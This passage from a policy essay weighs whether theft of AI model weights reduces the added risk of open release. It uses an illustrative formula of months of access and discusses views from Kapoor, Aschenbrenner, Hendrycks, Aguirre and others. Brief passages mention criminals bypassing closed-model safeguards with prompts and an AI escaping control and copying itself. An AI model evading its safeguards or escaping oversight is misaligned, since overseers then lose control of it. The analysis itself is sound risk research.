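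The public evidence is not enough to tell whether open release increases or reduces spying on laboratories. A better test would compare the number of attempted thefts before and after major open releases, separating attempts on weights from attempts on methods. Laboratories may have some records of such attempts, but they have not published them. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because since 2025 the models have become more valuable and at least some laboratories have improved their security. These changes affect how often spies try and how often anyone notices.

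## How much open release adds once theft is counted

Publishing a model's weights gives a state less if it would have stolen them anyway. Estimating how much less requires comparing, for each type of actor, a world where the developer publishes the weights with one where it doesn't.

### Marginal risk

The comparison comes from the idea of *marginal risk*. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. An open model that repeats what anyone can read about a virus on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

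*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) addresses a similar question about publishing AI research. It uses "counterfactual possession" to mean the extent to which attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge without publication.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend six steps for assessing a type of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
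2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary assessments, open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people. The assessment of software flaws dates from February 2024, more than two years before AISI measured the jump in closed models' cyber capabilities, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

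An analyst can compare open release with either of two baselines, the present situation or a hypothetical alternative such as offering the model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed alternative is safe, because a provider's safeguards can fail. The theft argument adds that the model's weights can also be stolen, so it is a claim about the baseline.

Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that analysts often find it hard to agree on a baseline for measuring what a release adds. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other leading open models did about as well. The release therefore added little compared with those models, but much more compared with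 a world without strong open models. According to Zhang, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risks.

### Months of access

A stolen model loses much of its advantage once a comparable open one exists, so months are a convenient unit. For each actor,

marginal effect of release = expected months of usable access with release − expected months without it

The count starts on the day the developer could publish the weights and stops when a comparable open model arrives, *T* months later. Let *r* be the chance that the actor can use published weights, *q* the chance that it would otherwise get usable access through theft or a leak, and *t* the number of months that would take. Then

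marginal effect = *r* × *T* − *q* × (*T* − *t*)

If *t* is longer than *T*, theft comes too late to matter and the second term is zero.

All the inputs in the following examples are invented. Suppose a comparable open model arrives after six months, and a state that can certainly run the weights has a 90 per cent chance of stealing them after one month. Release then adds

6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 months

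If better security reduces the chance of theft to 30 per cent, release adds

6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 months

A criminal group has a 90 per cent chance of being able to use published weights and a 7 per cent chance of usable access through a leak. Even if the leak happens on the first day, release adds

0.9 × 6 − 0.07 × 6 = 5 months

The 7 per cent figure favours the theft argument, because the earlier illustrative estimate for public leaks was only 1 to 5 per cent over a whole year. The next table adds a smaller state and an amateur.

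| Actor | Can use published weights | Access without release | Months with release | Months without | Release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable state, weak security at the developer | 100% | 90% after one month | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Capable state, stronger security | 100% | 30% after one month | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Smaller state | 100% | 10% after three months | 6 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Criminal group | 90% | 7% from the first day | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
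| Amateur | 50% | 1% from the first day | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Amateurs gain fewer months from open release than criminal groups do, because many amateurs could not run the model or pay someone to host it. Theft and leaks still reduce the gain less for amateurs, criminal groups and smaller states than for capable states.

Distillation reduces the figures somewhat. Suppose the state with a 30 per cent chance of theft could also distil an imitation that is half as useful as the original and is ready after three months. If the theft fails, the imitation is worth 1.5 months of access to the original. Release then adds 3.5 months on average instead of 4.5. Distillation may also make the comparable open model arrive sooner, but a value of *T* based on measured lags already includes that effect.

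Criminals can also misuse the closed model with prompts that get around its safeguards. If the criminal group had a 20 per cent chance of being able to do this throughout the six months, independently of any leak, release would add 3.9 months instead of 5.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies the lead time and the chances of theft and leaks. The state still needs one month to steal the weights, and any leak still happens on the first day.

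| Months until a comparable open model | State, 90% theft | State, 30% theft | Criminals, 1% leak | Criminals, 7% leak | Criminals, 30% leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 7.2 |

A shorter lead time reduces what release adds for everyone, but by very different amounts. For the state that will probably steal the weights, cutting the lead from twelve months to six reduces what release adds by only 0.6 months. The chance and date of the theft matter much more. If that state needed four months instead of one to steal the weights, release would add 4.2 months rather than 1.5.

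For the criminal group, the lead time matters most. Cutting it from six months to three halves what release adds. The chance of a leak would have to rise from 7 to almost 50 per cent to have the same effect on its own. If a lack of hardware cut the group's chance of using the weights, whether released or leaked, from 90 to 20 per cent, release would add only 1.1 months. Such a low figure is less likely after a release, because the group could use a commercial host or a smaller version of the model.

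Someone worried mainly about criminals therefore learns more from measurements of how far open models lag than from forecasts of theft. The lag that matters is in the dangerous capability itself, and in Epoch's figures the lag was longer for hacking than for general capability.

An average can also hide the chance that no comparable open model arrives. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that competitors normally catch up even without theft, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability and developers with smaller budgets can reach it later. But one of those developers still has to publish its model. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a comparable open model after six months and a 20 per cent chance of none for three years, perhaps because China has stopped its companies from publishing, the average wait is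 twelve months. Release then adds ten months for the criminal group instead of five.

Counting on other developers' releases can also lead companies to understate their combined effect. Suppose three companies can publish equally capable models two months apart, and nobody else would publish one for 18 months. The first company can correctly claim that its release adds only two months. Once it has published, each of the others can claim that its own adds nothing. Yet together they give the public 18 months of access that it would not otherwise have had.

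The January edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a related danger the "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one. It recommends that companies or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable, then compare each release with that fixed limit. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change warrants a different threshold.

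### States or many small actors

In the example, the state that faces weak security would get 75 per cent of its access to the model even without release, while the criminal group would get about 8 per cent. If all the feared harm came from that state, and harm rose in proportion to months of access, counting theft would reduce the harm attributed to release by 75 per cent. If all of it came from criminal groups, counting theft and leaks would reduce it by about 8 per cent. If each accounted for half, the reduction would be about 41 per cent.

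Months of access are a poor measure of harm when a single successful use is enough to cause it. A group that wants instructions for making a virus needs the model for only an afternoon. Release raises such a group's chance of getting access during the six months from 7 to 90 per cent.

How much those six months matter depends partly on the group's patience. Zhang wants developers to specify an attacker's time horizon before testing a model, along with its technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure and money. A group that plans over two years can wait for the comparable open model, so an earlier release might only bring its attack forward. The six-month delay still helps if defenders prepare or the police catch the group in the meantime.

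The types of actor are also hard to consider separately, because a release reaches all of them at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users, who then need little skill. Several contributors to the framework work at Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in how people assess open release.

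The same framework suggests that misuse of the largest open models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models are expensive to run and retrain. This gives the theft argument little support, since actors who can afford to run such a model may still be unable to steal one from a leading laboratory. A criminal group, for example, could rent 32 accelerators without having any realistic chance of stealing Claude's weights.

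### Whether the answer to theft is better security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shares Zuckerberg's view that American laboratories are easy to rob but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he calls for security strong enough to keep out states, including isolated data centres and government vetting of staff. He cites a security expert who thought that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if they were its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the chance below 10 per cent would take more or less a government project.

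Aschenbrenner also answers people who think the United States can lose its secrets and stay ahead by moving faster. He thinks China might build more data centres and take fewer precautions. He adds that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very advanced AI safe, for example through six extra months of safety research, while a lead of one or two months would not. He also warns that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same models, and compares this to nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep from rogue states even though their own arsenals would remain superior.

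His nuclear comparison is a good answer to Zuckerberg's confidence in speed, because a dangerous state can still use what it has even if others stay ahead of it. But whether state-proof security is worthwhile depends on how large a lead it would protect.

Aschenbrenner would accept a 10 per cent slowdown from security, because keeping an advantage at 90 per cent of the speed is better than losing it altogether. Over a year, that slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress. If security reduces the chance of theft from 90 to 30 per cent, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, then security preserves 60 per cent of the lead on average. This is more than the progress lost if the lead is longer than two months. If security slows research by a quarter, the lead has to be longer than five months. The larger slowdown may be more realistic, since *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on LessWrong,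 expects state-proof security to slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot".

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they protected their methods. Epoch's average for 2026 is only four months, although it measures the lag of open models rather than of a particular country. On these figures, a 10 per cent slowdown would be worthwhile and a 25 per cent slowdown would not. The calculation treats every month of lead as equally valuable, but Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China, and his main concern is a future model that can automate AI research.

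His conclusion also exposes a weakness in the theft argument. In the example, better security raises what release adds for the state from 1.5 to 4.5 months, so a developer could make its own release look less harmful by guarding the model badly. Poor security gives the developer more reason to fix it than to publish the weights.

### Whether to accept theft by rivals and keep weights from everyone else

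Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think it implausible that a laboratory can stop the most capable states from stealing its weights. Trying would take years, slow American research and drive away many of the Chinese researchers it depends on. They propose instead to protect weights against well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who want to leak a model for ideological reasons. They think that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons.

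Under the formula, release still adds about five months for a criminal or terrorist group that could not steal the model, even if a capable state is certain to steal it. A developer that can't keep China out therefore still has a reason not to publish the weights.

They count small pariah states among the rogue actors that must not get dangerous models, but security designed to stop terrorists may not stop a state with good hackers. A superpower might also share its stolen copy with a smaller ally or lose it to another thief.

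Withholding American weights also achieves less if others publish comparable ones. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement against publishing models with the abilities of an expert virologist. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention and argue that no state benefits when terrorists can make such weapons. They would also track advanced chips to keep rogue actors from obtaining large numbers. Chip tracking would limit a group that wanted to run thousands of AI agents, but not one that needed only a single set of instructions and could rent a server for a few days to get it.

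They rely on deterrence between superpowers. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that seeks decisive dominance through AI, much as nuclear powers would retaliate against an attack. The possibility of theft doesn't show that this deterrence would work. A spy who can copy weights may also be able to corrupt them, but deterrence requires rivals to recognise a dangerous project in time and make a believable threat to disable it. Theft could even weaken the motive for sabotage, since a state that can copy its rival's model has less reason to fear falling behind, unless the rival has far more chips to run it on.

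### Whether a breach is the same as a release

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, opposes both releasing AGI openly and relying on secrecy. His *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that AGI would lose its safeguards soon after it became widely available, "whether by design or by breach". He concludes that nobody should develop AGI until people can definitely keep it under control.

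A breach has much the same result as an open release only if the weights become public. If the thief keeps them private, most people still have no access. In the example, the criminal group had only a 7 per cent chance of usable access, even though a state had a 90 per cent chance of stealing the weights.

But Aguirre's greatest fear is a system that escapes human control, gathers resources and copies itself. One careless holder might be enough to cause that. If a state had a 90 per cent chance of stealing the model and would remove its safeguards, release would raise the chance that an unprotected copy exists by only 10 percentage points. The theft argument is strongest here, but Aguirre uses the same premise to argue against building the system at all, while Zuckerberg assumes that companies will build it.

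Aguirre's conclusion therefore requires not only that theft is likely, but also that a single uncontrolled copy could be disastrous and that the leading countries could agree to stop. Current models do not seem that dangerous, since thousands of versions without safeguards are already in circulation and none is known to have caused such a disaster. As for agreement, Aguirre acknowledges that slowing the race to AGI would not be easy. A milder step has some support. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for deliberately paced development.

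### Whether defenders need the same weights

People who favour wide access, including the signatories of the July 2026 letter, argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. But if only a state has stolen a model, defenders do not need it to be published, because they can still use it through its developer. Publishing it would also give it to criminals. The case for release is stronger if attackers of every kind already have the model, or if closed developers serve defenders badly, as when their safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

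Suppose 95 per cent of defenders could use published weights. If 80 per cent can already do the same work with the closed model, release gives the average defender 0.9 months of additional access. If only 30 per cent can, because of price or safeguards, it gives 3.9 months. The criminal group gains five months. With equal numbers of defenders and criminals, for release to do more good than harm, a month of access would have to help the average defender more than five times as much as it helps the average criminal in the first case, but only about 1.3 times as much in the second. Defenders probably outnumber serious attackers, which lowers both ratios.

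How much a month of access helps defenders depends on what they are protecting. Kapoor and colleagues argue that defenders have better access to their own systems and can find flaws before attackers do. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can be resilient, but note that power and water systems may go years without a fix. They think attackers also have the advantage in biology, because developing a defence against an engineered virus is slow and complex. Zhang adds that current AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the most important systems. The case for wide access is therefore stronger for browsers than for water systems or vaccine programmes.

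A delay before publication may help more than permanent secrecy or immediate release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that developers should not publish some very capable models, "at least not initially". According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let approved security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. In the example, waiting three months would halve what release adds for the criminal group, to 2.5 months, while approved defenders could use the model throughout. The developer would have to prevent theft and leaks during those three months.

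Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it already helps that open models lag behind closed ones. If closed models are safe and about six months ahead, he expects them to have about six months to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. He is concerned here with AI systems that try to take control, and he thinks defenders would have the advantage even after the six months.

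That argument supports letting open models trail the frontier, but not publishing the leading model, which would remove the six months of warning. Theft also shortens the warning, but only for what the thief might do. If a state steals the model after one month, people have one month to prepare for that state's actions and still have six before the public gets a comparable model.

Alexander is more worried about human misuse but would not spend political effort on a ban in advance. He thinks governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so he thinks a small attack would provoke action in time. This is hard to reconcile with his hopes for the six-month delay, which helps only if people prepare before anything goes wrong.

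He acknowledges that attacks may be too rare to provide the warning. Going from twice to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. Suppose attempts average one every two years. If deadliness doubled every four months, the nine doublings would take three years, and the chance of no attempt in that time would be 22 per cent. If it doubled every month, they would take nine months, and the chance would be 69 per cent. Even if the warning came, a government could stop new releases but not recall the weights people had already downloaded.
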